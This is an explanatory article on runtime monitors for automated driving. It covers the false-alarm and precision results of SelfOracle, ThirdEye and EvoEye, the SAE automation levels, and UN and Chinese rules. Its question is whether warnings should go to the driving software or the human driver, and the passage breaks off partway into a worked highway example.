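# Who should receive a self-driving car's runtime warnings: the driving software or the human driver

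## Runtime monitors, levels of automation and the two recipients of a warning

A runtime monitor observes a self-driving system while the car is driving and raises a warning when a score passes a threshold. It is meant to detect trouble shortly before it happens. The warning only has an effect if the driving software or a person acts on it. The driving software is the automated component that steers, brakes and accelerates, together with any backup controller. Engineers have to decide which of the two should respond, and this decision matters more when the monitor is wrong more often.

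*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of a runtime monitor. A neural network trained in sunny conditions steered a simulated car round a track for four laps. The monitor, SelfOracle, produced a score that measures roughly how badly a second network, trained only on normal driving, redraws the camera image. A high score means that the road ahead looks unlike the training data. The first lap was sunny and the score stayed low. On the second, light rain raised the score somewhat, and the car stopped following the centre of the road. The third lap was sunny again. On the fourth, in heavy rain at night, the score rose above the threshold and the car drove off the road. The simulated car had no driver to alert, so the example doesn't show who should have acted.

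### How a car can fail when nothing has broken

A steering network of this kind learns to imitate a human driver, a method called behavioural cloning. Stocco and colleagues drove ten laps by hand on each of three simulated tracks and collected 124,638 camera images, each paired with the steering angle the driver chose. Training adjusts the network until its output for a given image is close to the driver's angle. Engineers write no rules for bends or wet roads, so the network's ability comes entirely from patterns in those images.

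Such a network always produces an answer, even in conditions it wasn't trained for. Stocco and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on highways and then placed in a narrow city street. It will still output steering angles, and an angle that amounts to a guess looks like any other. The technical literature calls inputs from unfamiliar conditions like these "out-of-distribution". Collecting more data helps, but it can't cover every unfamiliar condition, because developers don't know exactly which ones are missing.

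Some driving systems are modular rather than a single network running from camera to steering wheel. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman describe this kind, in which a perception stage finds and classifies the objects around the car and a control stage plans a path among them. Perception errors can kill. In 2018 a pedestrian with a bicycle died after an automated Uber vehicle failed to detect and track them correctly. Sensors fail because of hardware malfunctions or outside influences such as weather, but a perception network can fail while every part of the car is working, simply because its training data contained nothing similar to the scene. A self-test that looks for broken parts would miss such a failure, which a runtime monitor is supposed to catch.

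According to Yatbaz and colleagues, a monitor can use the raw sensor data, the intermediate values inside the perception network, the network's final output, or a mixture of these. Some monitors don't measure unfamiliarity. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) translates rules from the UK Highway Code into logical conditions that a computer can check as the car drives, such as whether an oncoming vehicle is far enough away when the car pulls out to overtake. A rule-checker like this could flag a dangerous manoeuvre on a sunny, familiar road, where a monitor that scores unfamiliarity could give no warning. The unfamiliarity monitor could also raise a warning in strange weather that the car was handling well.

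### Correct warnings, false alarms and misses

Before anyone can count good and bad warnings, they have to settle what the warning is a warning of. A wrong steering angle is a poor candidate. Stocco and colleagues point out that nobody generally knows the best angle for a new stretch of road, and that a slightly poor angle may do no harm until several of them add up. They therefore look at the whole vehicle. A misbehaviour is a failure of the vehicle to meet its requirements, and the two kinds they try to predict are collisions and leaving the road. (Jerky steering or harsh braking could count as well, if the requirements cover comfort.)

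With that settled, each stretch of driving falls into one of four boxes.

| | A misbehaviour or hazard was coming | Nothing was coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **No warning in time** | Miss | Correct silence |

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct, so it depends only on the top row. In an invented example, a monitor warns in time of eight out of ten upcoming misbehaviours, but also gives 32 warnings when nothing was coming. Only 8 of its 40 warnings are correct, so its precision is 20%, even though it caught 80% of the misbehaviours. A developer can honestly report the 80%, but four out of five warnings are still false for whoever receives them.

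The table leaves out two complications. The first is that a monitor can correctly detect unfamiliar conditions when no failure follows. Suppose Stocco and colleagues had set their threshold low enough for the light rain on the second lap to trigger a warning. The rain was unfamiliar and the car was wandering from the centre of the road, but it did not leave the road, so anyone counting crashes and road departures would record a false alarm. The second is the unnecessary alarm, a warning about something real that needs no action from the recipient. A driver who is already braking for a cyclist gains nothing from a chime about the cyclist, but the warning still counts as correct and raises the precision figure.

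Lead time is the time between a warning and the misbehaviour it predicts. How much is enough depends on who has to respond. Two seconds might be plenty for software that only needs to apply the brakes, but far too little for a person who is reading a message. The same warning can therefore count as correct if it goes to the software and as a miss if it goes to the driver.

### Who must act when the system cannot continue

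Whether there is a person available to warn depends on the kind of automation in the car. SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in its document J3016. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The levels matter for routing a warning because they specify who must act when the system cannot continue.

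The standard's term for that action is the "fallback". It means either taking over the driving or bringing the car to a stable stop, called a "minimal risk condition". A manoeuvre the car performs by itself to reach that condition is a "minimal risk manoeuvre". At Levels 0 and 1 a person does all or much of the driving anyway, so the interesting cases start at Level 2.

| Level | While the system is working | Who acts when it cannot continue |
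|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system does all the driving; the person may look away but must stay available | The person, after a request or an obvious vehicle fault |
| 4 | The system does all the driving, within limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system does all the driving, wherever a human driver could manage | The system |

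NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, places the boundaries at the same levels. In *Levels of Automation*, it summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", states that the Level 3 user "must be available to take over upon request", and describes Levels 4 and 5 as "you ride".

At Level 2, the driver has to watch the whole time for events that the system cannot recognise or respond to, so a monitor's warning is only extra help. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, gave General Motors' Super Cruise as an example in an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). She explained that Super Cruise did not guarantee a warning whenever something went wrong, so it used a camera to check the driver's face and switched itself off if the driver stopped paying attention.

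The American regulator NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's FSD ("Full Self-Driving", which the driver must supervise despite the name) since October 2024. The cars have what the agency calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that should notice when poor visibility is impairing the driving software and warn the driver. It allegedly failed to do so properly, and the agency listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* lists conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust, and puts the number of cars under investigation at about 3.2 million. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for more information about a potential failure to alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond". If the agency is right, these were misses, and the complaint is partly about lead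 time. Under SAE International's division of roles, the drivers should have been watching the road anyway, though SAE describes those roles as technical, not legal.

Level 3 automation relies on warning the person in the driver's seat, who need not supervise the driving but must be able to notice a request to take over and respond to it. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can hear and act on without monitoring it. The driving software, rather than the person, must recognise that it is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for (its "operational design domain"), issue the request early enough, and keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. One of the standard's examples is a highway feature that needs visible lane lines. It can cross a short stretch of faded paint using other means, such as a digital map or the vehicle in front, but it issues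 a request when the lines disappear for longer.

The Level 3 user must also react, without any request, to failures that are obvious from the seat, such as a burst tyre. But SAE International does not expect the user to notice a fault that isn't apparent, and a steering network that is failing in unfamiliar rain may give no obvious sign until very late. A fault that the monitor misses is therefore worse at Level 3 than at Level 2, at least in theory, because there may be nobody watching the road.

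Even at Level 3, some warnings have to go to the software. Wendling argued that it makes no sense to hand over the driving in a safety- and time-critical situation, so the car has to deal with the emergency first and hand over afterwards. She noted that Germany had already written this into law. If the driver never responds, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. Some Level 3 cars may also be able to pull over where there is a free shoulder. They can't do so on a bridge without a shoulder, and they remain at Level 3 because the automated stop is not guaranteed.

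From Level 4 up, the system must reach a minimal risk condition on its own, and the person in the driver's seat, if there is one, may be asleep. Level 5 removes the restrictions on where and when the car can drive, but the car might still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road. A remote assistant can advise the car without driving it. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 car stops for a large object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. If the car needs a remote person to take the controls as its fallback, SAE classes it as Level 3.

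Researchers do not always use the levels as SAE defines them. Stocco and colleagues write that a monitor could alert the human driver at Level 4 or the main self-driving component at Level 5. Alerting the software at Level 5 fits those definitions, but alerting the driver at Level 4 does not, because a Level 4 system has to provide its own fallback and cannot depend on a driver to respond. Yatbaz and colleagues use the levels as SAE does, writing that an alert can hand control to a human at Level 3 or trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre at Level 4.

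A level also reflects only what the manufacturer intended. SAE International describes a person who has improperly fallen asleep in a Level 3 car but is still officially responsible for the fallback. The levels therefore define who is supposed to act on a warning, but that person may not do so.

### Informing, asking and triggering

There are two possible recipients, but designers can put a warning to three different uses, and it is easy to run them together.

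The mildest use of a runtime warning is to inform a person. A message that visibility is poor gives a Level 2 driver useful information without changing the driver's duties. ISO therefore excludes systems that only inform or warn from the levels of automation. A Level 4 car may alert its passenger that the motorway section is about to end and that it is time to resume driving. If the passenger sleeps through the alert, the car stops safely on its own. SAE International distinguishes this alert from a Level 3 request to take over, even though the two could look identical on a dashboard.

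Asking a person to take control is much more demanding. The signal is a takeover request (UN rules call it a transition demand), and at Level 3 it changes who is responsible for driving. It is worth sending only if the person has time to look up, work out what is happening and respond sensibly.

In the third use, the warning makes the software slow the car, switch to a backup controller or stop the car, without any action by a person. This response can be momentary, as with automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driver's role unchanged, or it can end the trip. A false alarm is a small annoyance if it only produces a message, but it interrupts someone if it requests a takeover, and it leaves a stationary car in the way of traffic behind it if it triggers a stop.

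A designer can choose more than one of these. In another of the standard's examples, one of a Level 3 car's radar sensors fails, and the car can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The car prompts the person to take over and keeps driving at a reduced speed for the several seconds this may take.

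## How a monitor raises a warning and how many warnings will be false

Stocco and colleagues published enough counts for readers to work out how often SelfOracle, the monitor in the four-lap example, would be wrong. SelfOracle dates from 2020, and newer monitors have outperformed it in simulators, but they still compare a score with a threshold.

### Scoring an image

SelfOracle uses only the picture from the car's central camera. It needs no access to the steering network, so an engineer could add it to a car without changing the driving software. The network that redraws the picture is called an autoencoder. It can't simply copy the pixels, because its first half compresses the picture into far fewer numbers than the picture has pixels, and its second half has to redraw the picture from those numbers.

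Because it has trained only on normal driving, the autoencoder redraws a sunny road well and snow or darkness badly. The mismatch between the original and the copy is the reconstruction error. For an original image x and a copy x′, each W pixels wide and H pixels high with C colour channels, the error is

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x − x′)²

In words: subtract the copy from the original at every pixel, square the differences and take the average.

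A single strange frame can raise the error without harming the driving, so SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames and compares that average with the threshold. Results changed little as the number of frames varied from 4 to 15. Scoring an image took about three milliseconds, so speed was not a problem.

### Setting a threshold without any crashes

Developers have a lot of data from normal driving but no representative collection of crashes in unforeseen conditions. They therefore can't use the ideal method of setting the threshold, which is to compare scores from just before such crashes with scores from safe driving. Instead, they can start from the rate of false alarms they will accept in normal driving, called ε (epsilon). With ε = 0.01, about 1% of normal driving should score above the threshold.

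Stocco and colleagues set the threshold by fitting a smooth curve to the errors from normal driving and using its tail. Sorting the errors and putting the threshold just below the top 1% is simpler, but this method fails for rarer alarms. Normal driving produces so few very high errors that any threshold above the largest recorded error would seem to have a false-alarm rate of zero. For the curve, Stocco and colleagues chose the Gamma distribution, which is lopsided and covers only positive numbers. They reasoned that if the error at each pixel follows a normal distribution, the sum of the squared errors should follow a Gamma distribution.

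Two numbers fix the curve, a shape α and a rate β, and a standard fitting method finds the pair that makes the recorded errors most probable. If F(x) is the share of the curve at or below x, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

The threshold is the error that only a share ε of normal driving should exceed. In one worked case, Stocco and colleagues obtained α = 15 and β = 392, which makes the average error α/β about 0.038. With those values, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.056 for ε = 0.05 and about 0.065 for ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.01, the monitor therefore warns only when the autoencoder's error in redrawing the road exceeds about 1.7 times the average.

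The chosen ε applies only to false alarms in normal driving like the driving used to fit the curve. It gives no figure for misses or for false alarms in fog. The fit also treats the images as independent, but neighbouring video frames aren't, so false alarms probably come in bunches.

### Results from 72 simulated drives

To find out how the monitor performs when things go wrong, Stocco and colleagues added weather and nightfall to a driving simulator. They ran three steering networks (DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur) on three tracks under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each. One condition was the normal sunshine of the training data, four added a single change (a day/night cycle, rain, snow or fog), and three combined the day/night cycle with one kind of weather. The weather built up and faded over 60 seconds, so a car could meet the same bend in drizzle on one lap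 and in a downpour on the next. The top speed was 30 mph. After a crash, the simulator put the car back on the road and let it continue.

The researchers then cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames before a misbehaviour, which left more than four seconds to react. A warning two seconds before the crash did not count as correct. An alarm in any harmless window counted as false.

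They tried several kinds of autoencoder. One of the two best was a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over the compressed numbers. Its totals across all three steering networks are below.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviours caught in time | 405 of 526 (77.0%) | 294 of 526 (55.9%) |
| False alarms in added weather or darkness | 1,027 | 619 |
| Precision | 28.3% | 32.2% |
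| False-alarm rate in added weather or darkness | 0.119 | 0.052 |
| False-alarm rate in normal conditions | 0.046 | 0.002 |

With ε set to 0.05 and 0.01, the formula kept false-alarm rates in normal conditions slightly below and well below ε, respectively. In the added weather, the rates were more than twice and five times ε. Tightening the threshold made the monitor miss another 111 misbehaviours and raised precision by only about four percentage points.

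Some summary scores make the same results look much better. The variational autoencoder has an area under the ROC curve of 0.924, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a random window from before a misbehaviour would score higher than a random harmless window about 92% of the time. But most of the alarms were still false, because there were far more harmless windows than windows from before a misbehaviour.

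A monitor can keep false alarms low by rarely raising a warning. Another version of SelfOracle, which predicts each frame from the frames before it, gave only 109 false alarms in the added weather at ε = 0.05, but it caught just 50 of the 526 misbehaviours. A third version gave no false alarms at ε = 0.01 and caught no misbehaviours.

The count of false alarms also depends on how repeat alarms are scored. Stocco and colleagues assumed that the first alarm would start some kind of recovery, so they left out any further false alarms that followed directly. The version that never gave a false alarm had no repeats to leave out, and its score covers 16,242 harmless windows. The score for the variational autoencoder at ε = 0.05 covers only 8,649. If the missing 7,593 windows are all repeat alarms, as the rule implies, then the monitor was above its threshold for about half of the harmless driving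 in added weather. Leaving out the repeats makes sense if the first alarm stops the car, but if the car carries on, whoever receives the warnings gets the repeats as well.

### False alarms per hour

An hour of driving contains 1,200 three-second windows, so the looser setting's normal false-alarm rate of 0.046 means about 55 falsely flagged windows an hour. The stricter setting's rate of 0.002 means about 2.4. In the added weather, the totals rise to about 143 an hour at the looser setting and 62 at the stricter one.

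These figures are calculated from simulator results and were not tested on drivers. The calculation assumes at most one alarm per window and, like the results it uses, leaves out repeats. The simulator recorded 10 to 13 frames a second, so 30 frames may last as little as 2.3 seconds, which would raise all of these figures by up to 30%. False alarms that come in bunches might also feel like fewer, longer episodes. Even so, the better of the two settings gives one false alarm every 25 minutes on a sunny, familiar road and misses 44% of the misbehaviours.

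Stocco and colleagues found that reducing ε further, to below 0.01, makes the monitor useless because the share of misbehaviours it catches also falls close to zero.

### Why rare failures make most warnings false

Even the precision of about 30% is optimistic, because the researchers arranged for the cars to fail. At the looser setting, about 6% of the windows they scored came shortly before a misbehaviour. A car sold to the public should fail far less often, and precision depends heavily on how often failures occur.

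Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let p be the share of windows that precede a misbehaviour, r the share of misbehaviours that the monitor catches (its recall) and f the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If one window in 10,000 precedes a misbehaviour, a monitor at the stricter setting (r = 0.56, f = 0.002) gives on average 0.56 correct warnings and 20 false ones per 10,000 windows, or a little over eight hours of driving. About 2.7% of its warnings are therefore correct. At the looser setting (r = 0.77, f = 0.046), fewer than 0.2% are correct.

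Even at one misbehaviour per 10,000 windows, a car would leave the road or hit something about every eight hours, which is still dreadful. At one misbehaviour per million windows, or about every 830 hours, only one warning in roughly 3,600 is correct at the stricter setting. Improving the recall, r, barely helps, because even perfect recall wouldn't double the number of correct warnings, so the false-alarm rate, f, has to fall. For half of the warnings to be correct at one misbehaviour per 10,000 windows, f would have to be about 0.000056, or one false alarm every 15 hours.

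The values of p in these examples are invented. Recall was measured with bad weather and darkness added, and the false-alarm rate was measured in normal sunshine, but a real trip would mix these conditions. Bad weather would raise the false-alarm rate but also make misbehaviours more common, so precision could be higher or lower. The calculations ignore repeat alarms, as the study did, and depend on the simulator's rates holding on a real road.

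The simulations show that a monitor's warnings are less reliable when failures are rarer. At ε = 0.05, the Chauffeur network had 121 misbehaviours that the monitor could have caught, against 196 for DAVE-2. The monitor performed better on Chauffeur, catching 81% of misbehaviours instead of 76%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.096 instead of 0.134. Yet its precision, the share of warnings that were correct, was only 20% on Chauffeur, against 33% on DAVE-2, because failures made up a smaller share of Chauffeur's driving. If the driving software improves and the monitor stays the same, a larger share of its warnings will be false.

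### Unfamiliar conditions and actual failures

Some of these false alarms arise because SelfOracle uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for danger, and they have little to do with where the threshold is set. Guérin and colleagues object to this approach in the title of their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*.

Stocco and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms in added weather to scenes that were unfamiliar but harmless. Much of that weather was too mild to make the car fail. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, including the sky and the trees, while a steering network may need little more than the edges of the road. Light snow can therefore make the reconstruction worse and trigger a false alarm without affecting the steering.

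Stocco and Tonella, in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe the problem as a difference in how the steering network and the monitor's autoencoder generalise. The monitor raises a false alarm when the steering network handles a new scene but the autoencoder doesn't. In the opposite case it misses a failure, which is worse. A small middle layer in the autoencoder causes false alarms because it reconstructs even normal images poorly, while a large one may reconstruct strange images so well that the monitor misses them.

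The monitor also raised false alarms in sunshine, on the same tracks it had trained on. Some stretches of a track supply far fewer training images than others, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct them less accurately, and the monitor treats these normal scenes as strange.

The opposite failure, a missed warning, can happen when a car drives badly in familiar conditions. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 20 deliberately damaged versions of a steering network, some of them trained on wrongly labelled data. They left the road even in ordinary sunshine. In one case the car went straight on at a right-hand bend, and SelfOracle's score passed the threshold only once the car was off the road, because the camera had shown a normal road until then. With its original averaging, SelfOracle predicted only 3% of these failures three seconds ahead. Using the highest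 score in each one-second window instead of the average raised this to 54%.

### Monitors that look inside the driving software

A monitor can measure the steering network itself. ThirdEye does this with attention maps, which are images showing how much the steering angle would change if each pixel of the camera picture changed slightly. It averages the maps from 20 copies of the picture with random noise added, because a single map is too erratic. In normal driving, the bright areas of the map follow the edges of the road, but shortly before a failure they may spread into the background.

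Stocco, Nunes and colleagues tried three ways of turning the maps into a score. One of the two best methods measured how much the map changed between consecutive frames and took the highest value in each one-second window. The threshold again came from a Gamma distribution, with ε = 0.05. Their test included 349 failures, two thirds of them from the damaged networks. Averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead, this method caught 99% of failures with a precision of 44%. SelfOracle, also using the highest value in each window, caught 86% with a precision of 31%.

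That was a real improvement in catching failures, but more than half of the warnings were still false. It is also hard to tell what the precision means for driving, because the researchers write in one place that they counted false alarms in normal drives and in another that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. The design target, a 5% false-alarm rate on one-second windows, is clearer and would mean 180 false windows an hour in normal driving. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues accepted this because they considered a missed failure far worse than an annoyed driver. That seems right for a single warning but is harder to defend at 180 an hour.

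Another way to monitor the driving software is to use *deep ensembles*. A developer trains several steering networks separately and runs them side by side. Confidence is high if they agree on the steering angle, but something may be wrong if their answers differ widely. MC-Dropout, a related method that needs less computing power, runs one network many times, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and measures how much the answers vary. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares the two in simulation. The deep ensembles caught most misbehaviours without any false alarms, even with fairly few networks. The small number of networks matters because Stocco and Tonella had expected ensembles to need too much computing power for use in a moving car.

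How much a test with no false alarms proves depends on its length. As a rule of thumb, if an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n (with 95% confidence). If a monitor raised no false alarms in 3,000 three-second windows, or two and a half hours, its false-alarm rate could still be 0.001 per window, which is more than one false alarm an hour. In a car that rarely fails, most of the monitor's warnings could then be false.

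### A 2026 monitor trained on collisions

The monitors from 2020 to 2024 mostly watched small steering networks on simulated tracks, and their results are now dated. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, used something closer to a complete self-driving system. They ran Baidu's open-source Apollo, which has separate stages for perception, prediction, planning and control, in the CARLA simulator. Their monitor reads the messages from all four stages over the last five frames, or a quarter of a second, and estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. It learns from simulated collisions, so it can look for signs of danger directly instead of relying on unfamiliarity.

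Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor in two situations, a highway where other cars cut in and a junction without a protected turn. At a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor flagged all 25 highway collisions, with a median warning time of 4.2 seconds. At the junction it flagged 98 of 99, with a median of 2.8 seconds. Precision, the share of flagged simulated runs that involved a collision, was 37.3% on the highway and 79.0% at the junction.

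The published precision and recall are enough to work out how many harmless runs set off at least one alarm. The monitor built for comparison is an autoencoder in the style of SelfOracle that reads the same internal messages.

| Monitor and target false-alarm rate | Highway collisions flagged | Harmless highway runs with an alarm | Junction collisions flagged | Harmless junction runs with an alarm |
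|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5% | 24 of 25 | 50 of 50 | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 |
| EvoEye, 5% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| EvoEye, 1% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

The 5% false alarm target applies to single frames, and the system produces 20 frames a second. Highway runs lasted about 22 seconds on average, so a false alarm had several hundred chances to occur in each run. This is how the monitor can go off in 84% of harmless runs. Requiring three alarming frames in a row before warning reduced the number of harmless highway runs with an alarm only from 42 to 39.

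False alarms also affect the detection figures, because a monitor that goes off in most harmless runs will go off in most dangerous ones too, partly by luck. Cheng and colleagues criticize the simpler monitors in their comparison for this. One of these, a rule based on the time left before two vehicles would collide, flagged every collision at the junction at the 5% target. Its precision was 75%, exactly the share of junction runs that ended in a collision, so it must have gone off in every run. It also gave only 1.1 seconds of warning.

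EvoEye is clearly better than chance, and its scores for individual frames support that. Its median highway warning time of 4.2 seconds calls for some caution, though, because the researchers labelled a frame unsafe only if a collision followed within three seconds. At least half of the highway warnings therefore began on frames labelled safe. Some of these warnings may reflect early signs of real trouble, and others may be false alarms that happened to come before a crash. Cheng and colleagues note that a longer warning time isn't always better, for much the same reason.

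At the stricter setting, the monitor gives four false alarms in 33 harmless junction runs and misses about a third of the collisions. These results look the most usable, but the monitor's 94% precision depends on the fact that three quarters of the junction runs ended in a collision. If only one run in 1,000 did (again an invented number), the same monitor would give about 121 false alarms and 0.65 correct warnings per 1,000 runs, and its precision would drop to about 0.5%.

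To improve the monitor, the researchers then ran six more hours of simulation, using its errors to choose which situations to simulate next. At the 5% target, the share of unsafe junction frames it detected rose from 64.8% to 75.0%, while precision fell from 71.1% to 68.5%. On the highway, both rose somewhat. The extra training mainly helped the monitor detect more danger and did much less to reduce false alarms.

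### Cutting false alarms with harmless driving data

Stocco and Tonella tried to reduce false alarms. A car in use collects huge numbers of images of uneventful driving. These are of little use for training it to steer, since nobody has recorded the correct steering angle for each one. An autoencoder doesn't need such labels because it is trained to reproduce the image it is given. The monitor can therefore be trained on these images to treat a wider range of harmless driving as normal.

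It is hard to know which alarms were false, so the researchers checked each one against how well the car was driving at that moment. They used two separate measures, the steering network's own uncertainty, estimated with MC-Dropout over 128 passes, and the car's distance from the centre of the road. The distance limit was 1.5 metres on two tracks and 0.5 metres on the narrower third track. If an alarm came while the car was driving well, they called it a likely false alarm and used the image for retraining.

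Adding copies of these images makes the training set larger and can make the autoencoder worse at redrawing scenes it used to redraw well, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Stocco and Tonella got better results by weighting each image according to how badly the autoencoder had redrawn it. This gives poorly redrawn images more influence on the retraining and keeps the training set the same size.

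In the configuration they judged best, likely false alarms in sunny conditions fell from an average of 149 frames per track to 11 with the uncertainty measure and to 3 with the distance from the centre. When the monitor predicted failures in rain three seconds ahead, precision rose from 70% to 90% and recall from 73% to 91%. The size of the middle layer mattered a lot. With the very small layer that SelfOracle originally used, retraining still left about 60 likely false alarms per track.

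These are large gains from data that would otherwise be discarded, but the test conditions were favorable. The test used a single type of steering network, and rain was the only cause of failure. The false alarms that disappeared came from sunny drives on the same tracks that supplied the retraining images, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle false alarms in light rain or mist, where SelfOracle had most of its trouble. By Bayes' rule, the 90% precision would also fall on a real road, where failures are rarer than in the test.

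Stocco and Tonella warn that retraining can cause the monitor to miss real dangers. If a car gets through a dangerous scene without visible trouble, the method would label the alarm as false and train the monitor to accept similar scenes, where the car might crash next time. They didn't see this happen in their experiments, where the monitor still caught most failures after retraining. They also point out that leaving false alarms uncorrected isn't safe, because a car that brakes or pulls over in response to one can create a new hazard.

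## Deciding who should receive the warning

Stocco and colleagues would send SelfOracle's warnings to the driver at Level 4 and to the software at Level 5. This doesn't fit a Level 4 system, which can't depend on a driver. The levels appear to be off by one. Sending warnings to the driver at Level 3 and to the software at Levels 4 and 5 would match the definitions of SAE International and NHTSA, whose website Stocco and colleagues cite.

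Even the corrected rule does not account for lead time. Stocco and colleagues also did not test either route. They ran SelfOracle on recorded images after the simulated drives had finished, so no driver heard an alert and no backup system took over.

### What the rules already settle

Regulators have already made part of the decision. The main rules are China's mandatory standard and those of a UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29).

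UN Regulation 171 on "driver control assistance systems" covers Level 2 cars and is listed as "in force" in the Official Journal of the European Union (*UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). According to market analysts at S&P Global, it allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes initiated by the system, but the driver stays responsible and the car must monitor the driver constantly. A carmaker could add a runtime monitor that warns the driver or applies the brakes, but the driver would remain responsible in either case.

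Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The software drives, and when it can't continue, it first sends the driver a transition demand, or takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond in the time allowed, the software carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to S&P Global, the regulation now extends to speeds of up to 130 km/h and to automated lane changes, but each country has to write it into national law before such a system can be used on its roads. Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany are among the few that have.

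In June 2026 WP.29 adopted much broader rules for automated driving in two legal forms, one for each of two international vehicle agreements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, refers to them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The technical regulation entered the UN's registry on 24 June. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a consensus vote that included China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining.

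Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) had both given a likely wait of about a month.

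The new UN technical regulation sorts automated features by whether they need a person. AUTOCRYPT's company summary, *The UN GTR for ADS*, calls the two groups ADSF-1 and ADSF-2. An ADSF-1 feature needs a "fallback user" who resumes control on request, and it must verify that this person is ready before handing over. An ADSF-2 feature works without one. If nobody responds, or nobody is there to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" (a safe and controlled state). The ADSF labels are more useful than level numbers for deciding who to warn, because they are based on whether a design may rely on a person.

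Some confusion remains. In April 2026, SAE proposed correcting a passage in the rules' draft guidance that would have let ADSF-2 features meet a lower standard for the final stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes the revised wording, under which both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. The guidance is still unfinished, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date.

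That guidance will matter because the rules contain few fixed tests. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring cars already in use and on a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that a Japanese representative explained this to WP.29 in March. So a manufacturer would presumably have to defend its choice of recipient in the safety case.

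China's standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is ready and able to take over, as China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, and manufacturers must explain to users their responsibilities. The standard does not apply to automated parking, and the industry ministry released it on its website on 4 August, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, it was published on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027 for new types of vehicle and on 1 July 2028 for all types.

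If the driver fails to take over, the Chinese standard requires a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the car must be capable of changing lanes to complete it. The February 2026 draft similarly required the car to move itself to a place that doesn't hinder traffic and stop there, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) gives the example of a driver who has a stroke or passes out.

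Under both the UN and the Chinese rules, a Level 3 car must be able to stop without the driver's help. The software therefore needs a response ready in every case, and the engineer's remaining decision is whether the car should first ask the driver to take over.

### Five questions in order

For the part that the rules leave open, a designer can work through these questions:

1. Who has the duty to act?
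2. Who can act within the lead time?
3. Who has the information to act well?
4. Is the driver available at this moment?
5. What does a needless response cost?

The order matters because duty and time can rule a recipient out altogether, whereas cost only helps to choose among those who remain.

The level of automation and the rules above determine who has the duty to respond to a warning, and the design may depend only on whoever has that duty. It can still let others act or keep them informed. For example, automatic emergency braking can act before a Level 2 driver does, and a Level 4 passenger might like to know why the car is pulling over.

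### Four seconds at 108 km/h

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres a second), and the monitor gives a warning four seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle, which is about as much warning as the better simulated monitors gave. The obstacle is 120 metres away, and the driver is reading a message.

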